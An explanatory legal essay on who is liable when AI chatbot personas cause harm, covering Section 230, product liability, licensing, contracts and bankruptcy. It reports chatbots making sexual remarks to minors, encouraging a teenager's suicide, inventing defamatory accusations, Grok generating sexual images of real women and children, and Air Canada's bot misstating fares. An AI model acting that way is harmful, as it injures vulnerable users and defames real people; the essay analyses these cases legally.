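OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence in Vandana Joshi's lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. Because her case partly concerns factual answers, OpenAI can argue that people have a right to receive the information. Joshi can argue, as the relatives did in *Rice*, that the right does not cover detailed help with a murder.

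## Does Section 230 protect the companies?

A company sued over a persona's words can also argue that they came from somebody else. Section 230, a 1996 US statute, protects online services against most civil claims over what other people post, so someone libelled on Facebook usually has to sue the author of the post, not Meta. But a service loses this protection for content it helped to create, and a persona's replies come from a model that the company chose and runs. Section 230 is therefore a doubtful defence for companies behind most personas, though it may still cover parts of what some personas say.

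### The words of the statute

In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's accusations against a brokerage firm, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that never removed anything would have been safer from liability. With Section 230, Congress wanted to let companies take down offensive posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

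The central provision, section 230(c)(1), is a single sentence of 26 words. A company that relies on it has to meet three conditions:

- It is a "provider or user of an interactive computer service". Almost any website or app qualifies, including a chatbot service.
- The claim would make it "the publisher or speaker" of some information.
- That information came from "another information content provider".

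The statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a single text can have several providers. If the company is one of them, it cannot use the defence for that text, even if a user is one too.

Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends on the legal duty behind it. Section 230 bars a claim if the duty would force the company to monitor other people's content, according to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Kentucky's claim that Character.AI misled the public about safety involves a different duty, to keep one's own promises. Because the claim relies on the company's own statements, Section 230 should not bar it, regardless of who wrote the characters' lines.

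Section 230 bars some claims about a product's design but not others. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour, because the claim concerned Snap's own filter rather than anyone's message. But in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court barred design claims by a man who had met adult abusers through the dating app at 15, because the features he criticised served to connect users with each other. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, accordingly says only that design claims have "sometimes proceeded". Persona cases look more like *Lemmon*, since the user is talking to the company's model rather than another user.

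Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so it would not be a defense to a federal charge of enticing a minor. But it overrides inconsistent state laws, including most criminal ones. OpenAI could therefore raise it against Florida's criminal investigation, which is based on state law.

### When a service helps to create content

The leading case on shared authorship is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com helped people find and rent out spare rooms. Before users could search or advertise, they had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, mostly by choosing from menus. Housing groups said this broke anti-discrimination law. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop those answers because it wrote the questions and made users reply. The site kept its protection for a blank "Additional Comments" box, even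 though some users filled it with demands about race or religion.

Under the court's test, a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Making the content better or easier to read is not enough. The judges gave the example of a user who writes that somebody "did not steal the artwork". A website that corrects the spelling keeps its protection, but one that deletes "not" loses it, because that makes an innocent sentence libelous.

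Losing the defence does not make a company liable. Roommates.com lost it but still won its case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit ruled that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a housemate.

### From quotation to free composition

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that Section 230 protection depends on the technical details of each system. It distinguishes systems that only quote, systems that retrieve documents before answering, basic models that compose freely, and models trained on human feedback. Suppose someone asks each system whether a particular dentist is safe.

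A system that only quotes might find a forum post in which a patient accuses the dentist of drinking, and display it word for word. The patient made the accusation, so the company has a good defence. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) supports that defence even when the quotation misleads. Google's search results had shown Colin O'Kroley's name just after the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case listed on the same page. O'Kroley sued, and the Sixth Circuit held that automatically shortening the text was not a material contribution to the alleged libel.

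A system that retrieves and summarises might find three posts by patients who thought they smelled alcohol, and report that the dentist "operates drunk". A faithful summary has some claim to protection. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Yelp did not become the author of its users' reviews by averaging them into a star rating. But the summary about the dentist states the patients' suspicion as fact, which is much like deleting the "not". A court would have to compare the answer with the posts, so the company would need to keep a record of what the system retrieved. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, warns that even summaries of user reviews may count as new content.

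A model that composes freely might accuse the dentist of drinking when nobody had ever said so. The company could argue that the words came from the people who wrote its training data. However, Henderson and colleagues explain that a model can produce harmful text without having trained on any single problematic passage. According to an article in the Daily Journal, Eugene Volokh also points out that people build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and this doesn't excuse them from libel. The company's position would be better if the model had reproduced a real forum post from memory, but it might be unable to prove where the words came from.

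Training on human feedback involves the company more in what the model writes. If its workers or contractors rated confident answers above cautious ones, the company arguably contributed to the false certainty about the dentist. This may not change the result for a model that composes freely, because the company already looks like a creator of the text. The feedback matters more for a summary that Section 230 would otherwise have protected.

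If all such training counted as a contribution, a company could lose protection for using human feedback to make its model refuse dangerous requests. Congress passed Section 230 to stop the law from punishing services that tried to moderate content. The *Roommates.com* test reduces this problem because it depends on whether the company contributed to the illegality, and training a model to refuse does not. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific investments in safer design.

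### Whose words does a prompt produce?

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, and Ron Wyden, now a Democratic senator, wrote Section 230. Both think it does not cover text that a chatbot generates. Cox said in 2023 that when someone challenges ChatGPT's content as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", Reason reported. Wyden said the same of xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, but the two men's reading fits the text closely. Even so, Wyden told KLCC (2026), an Oregon radio station, that he would like the statute's coverage of AI tools clarified. Several bills in Congress would do that.

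Companies can answer that a chatbot produces nothing until a user asks. In *Roommates.com*, the court said that an ordinary search engine does not develop unlawful content when someone searches for a "white roommate", because it is a neutral tool. On this view, the model is also a tool, and a user who requests a libel is its author.

The argument works when the prompt already contains the illegal part. If a user types out a threat and asks for better grammar, the threat is the user's. The argument is weaker when the user asks for a threatening letter and the model generates the threats, because the user and the company then both contributed. It fails when the user asks an innocent question. Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and his request contained no accusation that Mark Walters had embezzled money. ChatGPT generated that accusation, whereas a search engine would have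 shown him pages that other people wrote.

Another argument for the companies relies on the statute's definition of a service provider, which includes suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A chatbot arguably digests the web, which would help its company meet the first condition, that it runs an interactive computer service. The company would still have to show that somebody else provided the words. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond digesting content and are not protected. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

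A company also cannot easily name the chatbot itself as the other provider. Reason describes the chatbot as the speaker, but raises the question of whether that makes its developer responsible for the words. Under the statute, a provider must be a "person or entity", and software is not a legal person. If the chatbot does not qualify, the company has to point to a user, a persona author or somebody whose writing was in the training data. If it cannot, the third condition fails, even if the words had no human author.

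### When a user writes the character

The defence is hardest to apply when a user wrote the character. Suppose a pupil on Character.AI creates a character based on a real teacher, Mr Hale, and writes in its description that he stole money from the school. When other pupils talk to it, the company's model repeats the accusation, adds that Hale once assaulted a colleague, and makes sexual remarks to a 14-year-old.

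The pupil wrote the description, so Section 230 protects the company for hosting it. That protection probably continues after Hale complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court protected AOL even though the victim of a hoax had repeatedly reported the false posts. Section 230 would also have given Character.AI some protection for hosting the page that a user made about Jennifer Ann Crecente, the murdered teenager, but not necessarily for what the character said.

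The result is less certain when the character repeats the theft accusation in conversation. The model generated the words, so the company created the sentence "in part". But the libel came from the pupil, and immunity under the *Roommates.com* test depends on who contributed to the illegality. The company could compare itself to a website that corrects spelling. Hale could reply that a confession in his own voice, adapted to each listener, is more damaging than a line on a profile page.

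The pupil supplied nothing about an assault. The company's model generated that accusation, so the company can't attribute it to anyone else and should lose the Section 230 defence for it.

Responsibility for the sexual remarks depends on what the description said. If it did not mention sex or flirting, the remarks came from the model. If the pupil wrote that Hale flirts with everyone, the company could cite *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003). In that case, a prankster created a fake dating profile of an actress by answering the site's questionnaire, and the Ninth Circuit protected the site because the prankster had chosen every answer. A persona's author chooses much less, since the word "flirts" does not determine what the model will say to a particular child. The company may also have known the child's age when the author did not. The company and the author would probably both be partly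 responsible, which is enough to defeat the company's defence.

The 14-year-old's messages complicate this further because they may have steered the conversation towards sex. Those messages are still the child's own words, though, and the parents would be suing over the replies.

The defence might work better for the pupil who wrote the character. Section 230 protects any "provider or user" of a service, and the pupil is a user. If Hale sued the pupil over the invented assault, the pupil could argue that this accusation came from another provider, the company. The pupil would still be liable for the story about the theft.

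Most authors on Character.AI write less than this pupil did, so the company can seldom trace a harmful reply to their text.

### Court rulings on AI tools

The closest rulings concern advertisements. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his image to promote fake investments. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Judge P. Casey Pitts of the federal court for northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising software helped determine how the advertisements looked. Pitts saw a factual dispute over whether the software was a neutral tool or had contributed to the advertisements' content, which he could not settle from the complaint.

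The same court went further on 24 March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*, another case about unlawful advertisements that third parties had produced with Meta's AI tools. It accepted that such advertisements could be "the creation of Meta". Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call this unprecedented. They note that the court could have relied on the narrower ground that Meta had materially contributed to the advertisements. *Bouck* allows a claimant to treat the company as the author, rather than as a contributor that shares authorship with the advertiser.

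*Bouck* helps people who sue over personas, because an advertiser who gives a tool instructions and a picture resembles a persona author who types a name and a greeting. But the ruling came on a motion to dismiss. It binds no other court, and the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes. Crowell & Moring add that neither *Forrest* nor *Bouck* set a fixed rule for how much a tool must contribute.

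In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the federal court in northern California held that X did not lose Section 230's protection by using AI to moderate content. The result makes sense because moderation means deciding what happens to other people's posts, which software can do as well as an employee can. Under *Ryan*, Character.AI could use AI to screen the descriptions that its users write without losing that protection. The case offers little help with a filter that checks the company's own model, since the model's output is not someone else's post.

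Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms when their algorithms recommend other people's content. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit protected Facebook against claims that its algorithms had suggested Hamas content to users. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit refused to protect TikTok after its algorithm showed a child a video of the "Blackout Challenge", a dare to choke oneself. The judges reasoned that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230.

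Under that reasoning, a company that claims First Amendment protection because a persona's replies express the company's own choices would struggle to argue, for Section 230 purposes, that somebody else provided them. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies avoided this contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive the replies.

### Has a court ruled on a chatbot's own words?

No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 applies to a chatbot's own words. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the statute's application to generative AI as an issue of first impression. The judges in *Walters v. OpenAI* and *Starbuck v. Google* decided those cases on other grounds.

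Character Technologies did not raise the Section 230 defence in *Garcia*. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence probably does not work for chatbots. It may also have been a tactical choice, and other companies have not followed it. OpenAI argued in its November 2025 response to the Raines that Section 230 bars their claims, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News story. The argument is hard to make in their case because ChatGPT wrote the replies to Adam Raine and no persona author was involved. The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco could produce the first ruling.

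A company that loses on Section 230 in a federal court in the western states now usually has to wait until the final judgment to appeal. That is the normal rule in federal courts, but litigants can appeal earlier if waiting would destroy an important right, such as a right not to stand trial at all. Meta said that Section 230 gave it that right when it appealed in litigation that includes thousands of lawsuits over allegedly addictive social media. The trial judge had found that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals by Meta and TikTok.

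Judge Jacqueline Nguyen disagreed, holding that the statute is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. Meta relied on the words "No cause of action may be brought", but Nguyen read them as overriding inconsistent state laws. She wrote that Congress says so plainly when it wants to spare a defendant the trial itself, and cited other statutes that use the phrase "immune from suit". A federal appeals court in Denver had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Nguyen also noted that the trial judge had let some claims continue only "for now", so there was no final decision to review.

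In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the EFF, Cope (2026) criticised the decision for making early dismissal harder. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start or permit an early appeal, but companies lose the automatic right to appeal before paying to gather evidence and go to trial. This increases the pressure on AI companies to settle. The ruling does not govern appeals in state courts, where most of the ChatGPT cases are.

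### Grok's sexual images

The dispute over Grok may test Section 230 better than a suicide case, because a user asked for each image. Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. Users could tag the account under a photograph, ask for a change and get the result as a public reply. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress people. Fortune (2026) reported that users targeted Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, and that she said some images depicted her as a minor. Lawyers for other victims say Grok generated and spread hundreds of thousands of explicit images of women and children before xAI restricted the feature on 8 January, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

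St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January, arguing that Section 230 does not apply because Grok's material is "xAI's own creation", as The Verge reported. A South Carolina woman brought a proposed class action in California, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), after Grok altered a fully clothed photograph of her to show her in a revealing bikini. Three Tennessee teenagers also sued in March, and *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified their case as a possible test of the statute.

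Musk blames the users. He warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences", and in July xAI sued one of them, Terry Harwood. It wants him to cover the cost of his victims' lawsuits under a clause in its terms of service, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). xAI could make a similar argument in a Section 230 defence, saying that the victim or the user supplied the photograph, the user typed "Remove her clothes", and Grok only carried out the instruction, much as photo-editing software would.

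This is a better argument than OpenAI has in *Raine*, because the user did ask for the harmful result. But it is still weak under the *Roommates.com* test. The original photograph was harmless and the instruction contained no image. Grok produced the realistic naked body that made the picture harmful, which is a far larger change than deleting the word "not". The user is responsible too, but the statute doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. Grok's model altered the picture and its account published the result, whereas a user of ordinary editing software makes each alteration and then decides whether to publish it.

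xAI's design choices may also count against it. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at 11, and that he chose it because it was less restrictive than other models. If that is true, the lack of restrictions helped to produce the illegal images. However, the plaintiff would have to show that this went beyond offering a general tool that people could misuse.

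Section 230 may still protect X when a user downloads one of Grok's images and posts it again. A submission to the Senate Commerce Committee argues that the statute should not cover a system's own output, but accepts that it may cover a platform for hosting what its users post, including material they made with AI. A victim could therefore have a claim over Grok's original reply but not over the hundreds of copies, although the copies may do more of the damage.

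None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on Section 230. The parties have mostly argued about where the cases should be heard, since X's terms direct its users to sue in northern Texas. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer to Texas of a lawsuit over nude images, Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). The class action was still in California before Judge Pitts, who decided *Forrest*, but xAI had asked him to send it to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings. Moving the cases to Texas could affect the results, because neither *Roommates.com* nor the Ninth Circuit's August ruling binds judges there.

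xAI has meanwhile used a different defence against the state of Minnesota, which banned AI tools that undress people in photographs and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company's lawsuit of 27 July relies on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. In October an appeals court temporarily blocked it, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. If xAI argues in that case that the images are its own expression, the plaintiffs in the other cases can quote the argument when it says that its users created them.

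## Who is liable among the developer, deployer, licensor and platform?

A victim whose claim survives Section 230 and the First Amendment still has to choose whom to sue, and courts apply a different test to each party behind a persona.

### The deployer

Claimants usually start with the deployer because two kinds of claim readily apply to it. As a seller, it can be liable for a defective product even if another company caused the defect. As an operator, it must take reasonable care over what it controls, such as the persona's instructions, the age of its users and its response to complaints.

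Many states protect a retailer from liability if it only passed on someone else's product, though often not if the manufacturer is insolvent. Few deployers would qualify, because they usually write the persona's instructions, add a memory or train the model further. A business that sells another company's product under its own name can also be liable as if it had made the product.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that a deployer gains little by blaming its chatbot. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not give the discount to people who had already travelled, as a page linked in the reply explained.

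Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. He awarded the passenger, Moffatt, about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

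The decision binds no other court, and Air Canada offered little evidence about its chatbot. The case concerned a customer who had relied on a false statement about the airline's own prices, and a companion chatbot's declaration of love doesn't fit that kind of claim. But Rivers's reason for attributing the chatbot's words to Air Canada applies to personas too, because their deployers also choose to put them in front of customers.

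### The developer as a supplier of parts

A developer that only supplies the model resembles the maker of a car part. In Florida and many other states, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm.

These rules usually protect the supplier of a sound, general-purpose material. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, which used it in jaw implants. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because it had not designed the implants and Teflon had many safe uses. A developer could make the same argument about a general model that a deployer turned into a seductive companion. But unlike Teflon, a model generates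 the speech at issue. If it encourages delusions no matter who deploys it, a claimant can argue that the component itself is defective.

In *Garcia*, Google argued that the complaint identified no Google component in Character.AI. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA, and Google had made the underlying technology public. Judge Anne Conway partly agreed with Google, reasoning that Character.AI's use of similar technology would not make Google a supplier. She relied on a case in which a company did not become a supplier of a generic drug when the drug's maker copied its label.

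But Megan Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology. To show that Google took part in integrating the model, she cited its cloud service, which supplied the specialised chips that ran the model. She said there would have been no product without them. Conway contrasted this with a case in which a company had worked with the carmaker Saturn on the design of its seats but had not substantially participated in integrating them. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell Setzer to read too much into its words.

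The cloud service is the weaker part of this argument. If renting out chips counted as helping to design a chatbot, Amazon and Microsoft would share responsibility for many AI products. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable for "supplying the digital infrastructure", but the ruling also depended on the allegation that the model came from Google. Google denied making the app "or any component part of it", and because the case settled, no court will decide who was right.

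Google's licence to use the startup's model has little to do with either theory, because Google took it five months after Sewell died.

### When does a supplier aid and abet?

Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which required her to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Google objected that nobody can knowingly assist a strict liability wrong, because a company can be strictly liable for a defective product without knowing of the defect. Conway rejected this because a helper may know of a defect even if the seller can be liable without knowing of it.

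Garcia relied on Google's internal research to show what the company knew. In 2021 the founders wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Its employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Conway held that these allegations, if true, went beyond ignored red flags and could show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

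That was a generous reading, because the warnings concerned an earlier model and a tendency that all chatbots share to some degree. Goldman notes that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google or Character Technologies had done since 2021 to correct the problem. He suggests that the finding of actual knowledge might not survive summary judgment if Google believed the problem had been fixed.

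Against the claim of aiding and abetting, Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a Supreme Court case over an Islamic State attack in Istanbul. A victim's relatives had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies recommended the group's posts to users and removed too few of them. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation, and the companies had treated the group like any other user.

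The Court drew on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a federal appeals court held Linda Hamilton liable for a killing her partner committed during a burglary. She had not known about the killing, but she had kept the accounts for his stolen goods for years. The two cases suggest that the closer and longer-lasting the help, the easier it is to infer that the helper took part willingly.

Conway considered Google more like Hamilton than like Twitter. Twitter's services were open to everyone, whereas Google allegedly supplied services that only sophisticated customers could get and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. The distinction is sound if the allegations are true, but evidence might have shown that Character Technologies had bought much the same service as Google's other large customers.

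Most developers are closer to Twitter, because they sell access to the same model on standard terms to thousands of businesses. The Supreme Court strengthened their position in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), when it refused to hold gun makers liable for aiding dealers who sold to traffickers, because failing to police customers was not enough. A developer might be liable if it trained a special model for a companion company after its own testers reported that the model was making sexual advances to children.

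### Hosted models and downloadable models

A developer can license a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and let deployers send messages to it through an application programming interface (API). Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run a copy.

A developer that offers an API keeps much more control. It can detect dangerous conversations, correct the model for every customer and cut off a deployer that breaks its rules. This control counts against it in a negligence case, because courts ask what the defendant could have done about the risk. Each complaint may also add to the developer's knowledge of the risk. But an API looks more like a service than a product, which helps the developer against a strict liability claim.

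Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies and normally cannot see how people use them, so it is hard to hold the developer at fault for failing to monitor a particular persona. A claimant would have to base the claim on the model as the developer released it, or on the decision to release it. Whether a free download is a product in commercial distribution is also debatable. Strict liability can cover a business that gives away samples, but generally not a hobbyist who shares something for free.

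The developer can also argue that the deployer changed the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer had reason to expect such alterations. Further training that removes a downloadable model's safeguards is a close parallel. In many other states, however, a manufacturer can be liable for changes it should have foreseen, and developers know that people remove safeguards this way.

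Character Technologies' chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that the company had cut costs by "post-training open-weight models" instead of developing its own, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Someone injured by a character running on one of these models could try suing the maker of the original model. But the maker would point to the extra training in its defense, and a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek might be hard to bring before an American court.

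### Persona authors and app stores

Strict product liability applies to people in the business of selling, so it excludes most persona authors. A teenager who writes a free vampire character is no more a seller than someone who posts a short story. An author who earns money from the character would be easier to treat as a seller.

A character's author can still be liable for their own wrongs, such as defaming a teacher in the character's description. They could also be liable for negligence if they publish a character that invites users into suicide pacts, because the danger is obvious. But the author would have a strong free-speech defence if the character was plainly fiction, and usually cannot see what it tells other people. Most authors could not pay a large judgment, and their home insurance typically excludes harm they caused deliberately. Suing them makes more sense as a way to get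 a character removed than to recover damages, especially as Section 230 may protect the company from liability for hosting what they wrote.

App stores are better able to pay. It is uncertain whether they are sellers, and the closest precedents concern Amazon. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer, though another company had sold it through Amazon's website. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), because Amazon had never owned the product.

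Apple and Google also keep copies of the apps they distribute, check them against their rules and often take a commission on subscriptions. Under *Bolger*, those facts would help a claimant. But a store has a better Section 230 defence than the deployer because another company makes the app. The stores could also argue that they review apps before release and cannot examine millions of later conversations.

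Age ratings may be a more promising basis for a claim against an app store. Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. A store that kept such a rating after learning that the characters had sexual conversations with children would itself be giving parents misleading information. Google told the court in *Garcia* that it did not distribute Character.AI, although its Play Store offered the app. Judge Conway let the claims against Google continue because of its alleged role in building the product, without relying on the store.

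### Founders and investors

People form companies partly to avoid personal liability for business debts. A court can disregard the company, or "pierce the corporate veil", only in unusual cases. Under Florida law, a claimant must show that a shareholder controlled the company so completely that it had no real independent existence. The shareholder must also have used the company for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that misuse must have injured the claimant.

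Garcia needed this theory to sue Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in Florida, because she conceded that the court otherwise had no jurisdiction over them. She alleged that they had personally coded much of the model, formed the startup to get around Google's safety rules, and returned to Google leaving "a shell of a company". The founders had filed no evidence against the theory because, they said, they had not realised she was relying on it. Conway kept them in the case and let Garcia gather evidence, but allowed them to object to jurisdiction again after 90 days.

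Claimants can hold an executive liable for a wrong the executive personally committed without piercing the corporate veil. For example, a founder who ordered a launch despite a specific warning could be liable for their own negligence. The Commonwealth of Kentucky named both Character.AI founders as defendants, and several families suing OpenAI have named Sam Altman. These plaintiffs will need evidence of what each man did, because holding a senior job is not enough. A founder may also have to pay damages personally, because directors' and officers' insurance usually excludes claims for bodily injury.

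Investors are harder to hold liable, since they normally risk only the money they put in. Google held a convertible note, a loan that could become shares, but Conway based Google's possible liability on the technology and services it had provided. Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case at a hearing in April 2025. Owning Google would not by itself have made Alphabet liable for Google's actions.

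### Licensed characters, voices and likenesses

Under the usual US rule, a trademark licensor is liable for defects in a licensee's product only if it substantially participates in the product's design, manufacture or distribution. If a film studio licenses a character to a companion app and the persona encourages a child to hurt herself, the license alone would not usually make the studio liable, even if the child's parents trusted the app because of the studio's name.

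General Motors licensed its Dexron II trademark to makers of transmission fluid, and some of their fluid was defective and damaged vehicles. In *Burkert v. Petrol Plus* (1990), Connecticut's Supreme Court held that GM was not liable because it had no part in making or selling the fluid. *Torres v. Goodyear* (1990) concerned a tyre that a related company had made under Goodyear's name. Goodyear had been closely involved in the tyre's design and production, and Arizona's Supreme Court held that it could be strictly liable.

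In Indiana, by contrast, a trademark licensor can be liable for an injury from a licensed product, but only for a share that reflects its part in designing, advertising, making and distributing it. The state's Supreme Court held this in *Kennedy v. Guess* (2004), in which a woman sued the fashion company Guess over an injury from an umbrella that carried its trademark under licence.

Trademark owners may lose their rights if they license a mark without controlling quality, so courts have generally held that ordinary quality checks are not substantial participation. Under that rule, a studio that reviewed a few sample conversations would probably be safe, but one that wrote the persona's instructions, approved each new version and advertised the app to children would be much closer to Goodyear.

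People usually control the commercial use of their voices and faces through publicity rights rather than trademarks. There is little law on whether a performer who licenses a voice is liable for a persona's words, but the trademark cases are the best guide. An actor who records some lines and leaves the rest to the company hasn't designed anything, but would take a greater risk by promising parents that the persona is safe. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for giving the shoes its seal of approval without testing them properly.

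Meta paid celebrities, including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench, to use their voices in its chatbots and, according to The Wall Street Journal, assured them that it would prevent sexual uses. In 2025, the newspaper's reporters tested Meta's chatbots in hundreds of conversations over several months, sometimes posing as children. In one, a chatbot with Cena's voice described a graphic sexual scenario to a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Meta called the tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but it restricted sexual role-play for minors and explicit conversations in the celebrities' voices.

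If a real child had been harmed, Meta would have been the obvious defendant, as both developer and deployer. The reported assurance would help the performers, because it suggests that they had tried to prevent such harm and that Meta controlled the chatbots' behaviour. They might also have their own claims for breach of contract or misuse of their identities. Their position would be weaker if they learned of the problem and kept collecting fees despite having a contractual right to withdraw their voices.

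One of Meta's chatbots used Bell's voice to play Anna, the princess she voices in Disney's *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorised Meta to put its characters in such scenarios. A persona can therefore combine a voice the deployer licensed with a character it had no licence to use.

Disney made a similar complaint to Character.AI in September 2025, demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission. Disney alleged that the chatbots infringed its copyrights and trademarks and that some of them sexually exploited children. Character.AI said it removed the characters. A company in Disney's position is not a licensor, and a victim would struggle to hold it responsible for a product it had not approved. The same reasoning applies to the owners of *Game of Thrones*, whom Garcia did not sue, unless they had licensed the Daenerys character.

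A year later, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character Technologies' intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. If Disney uses that technology to run its own characters, it will be the deployer and will have no licensee to blame for what the characters say.

### What contracts can change

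Companies try to settle in advance who will bear a loss. Their contracts usually rely on three devices:

- **Usage rules** restrict what a deployer may do with a model or character, for instance by banning sexual content for minors.
- **An indemnity** is a promise to pay the other company's losses if a third person sues. Meta's standard licence for its Llama models requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use.
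- **A liability cap** limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months.

None of these contract terms takes away an injured outsider's right to sue. Suppose a developer's contract with a companion app company caps the developer's liability at $200,000. If a user wins $5 million from the app company, the company may be able to recover only $200,000 from the developer. But the cap doesn't limit a user's direct claim against the developer, because the user never agreed to it.

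Usage rules can still serve as evidence, in the developer's favour if it enforced them and against it if it ignored reports of violations. An indemnity also has limits. California, for example, does not let people use contracts to escape responsibility for their own fraud or for injuries they deliberately cause.

Users accept terms of service, which may limit damages or send disputes to private arbitration. But minors can usually cancel their contracts. Garcia cancelled any contract that Sewell had made with Character Technologies, and Conway let her claim for unjust enrichment continue. That claim seeks the return of benefits that would be unfair for a defendant to keep, such as his subscription fees and personal data.

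### What bankruptcy does to claims

An indemnity protects its holder only if the company that gave it can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs combined with potential liabilities from lawsuits and attention from regulators. Bot Mutiny, citing 404 Media, reported that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy after agreeing to settle five cases, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Anyone with a later claim is in a worse position, because the filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. States can generally continue cases that enforce consumer protection laws, as Kentucky's does, but cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process.

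In a bankruptcy, injured people are usually paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share whatever remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. They may recover more if the company has liability insurance. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits against it.

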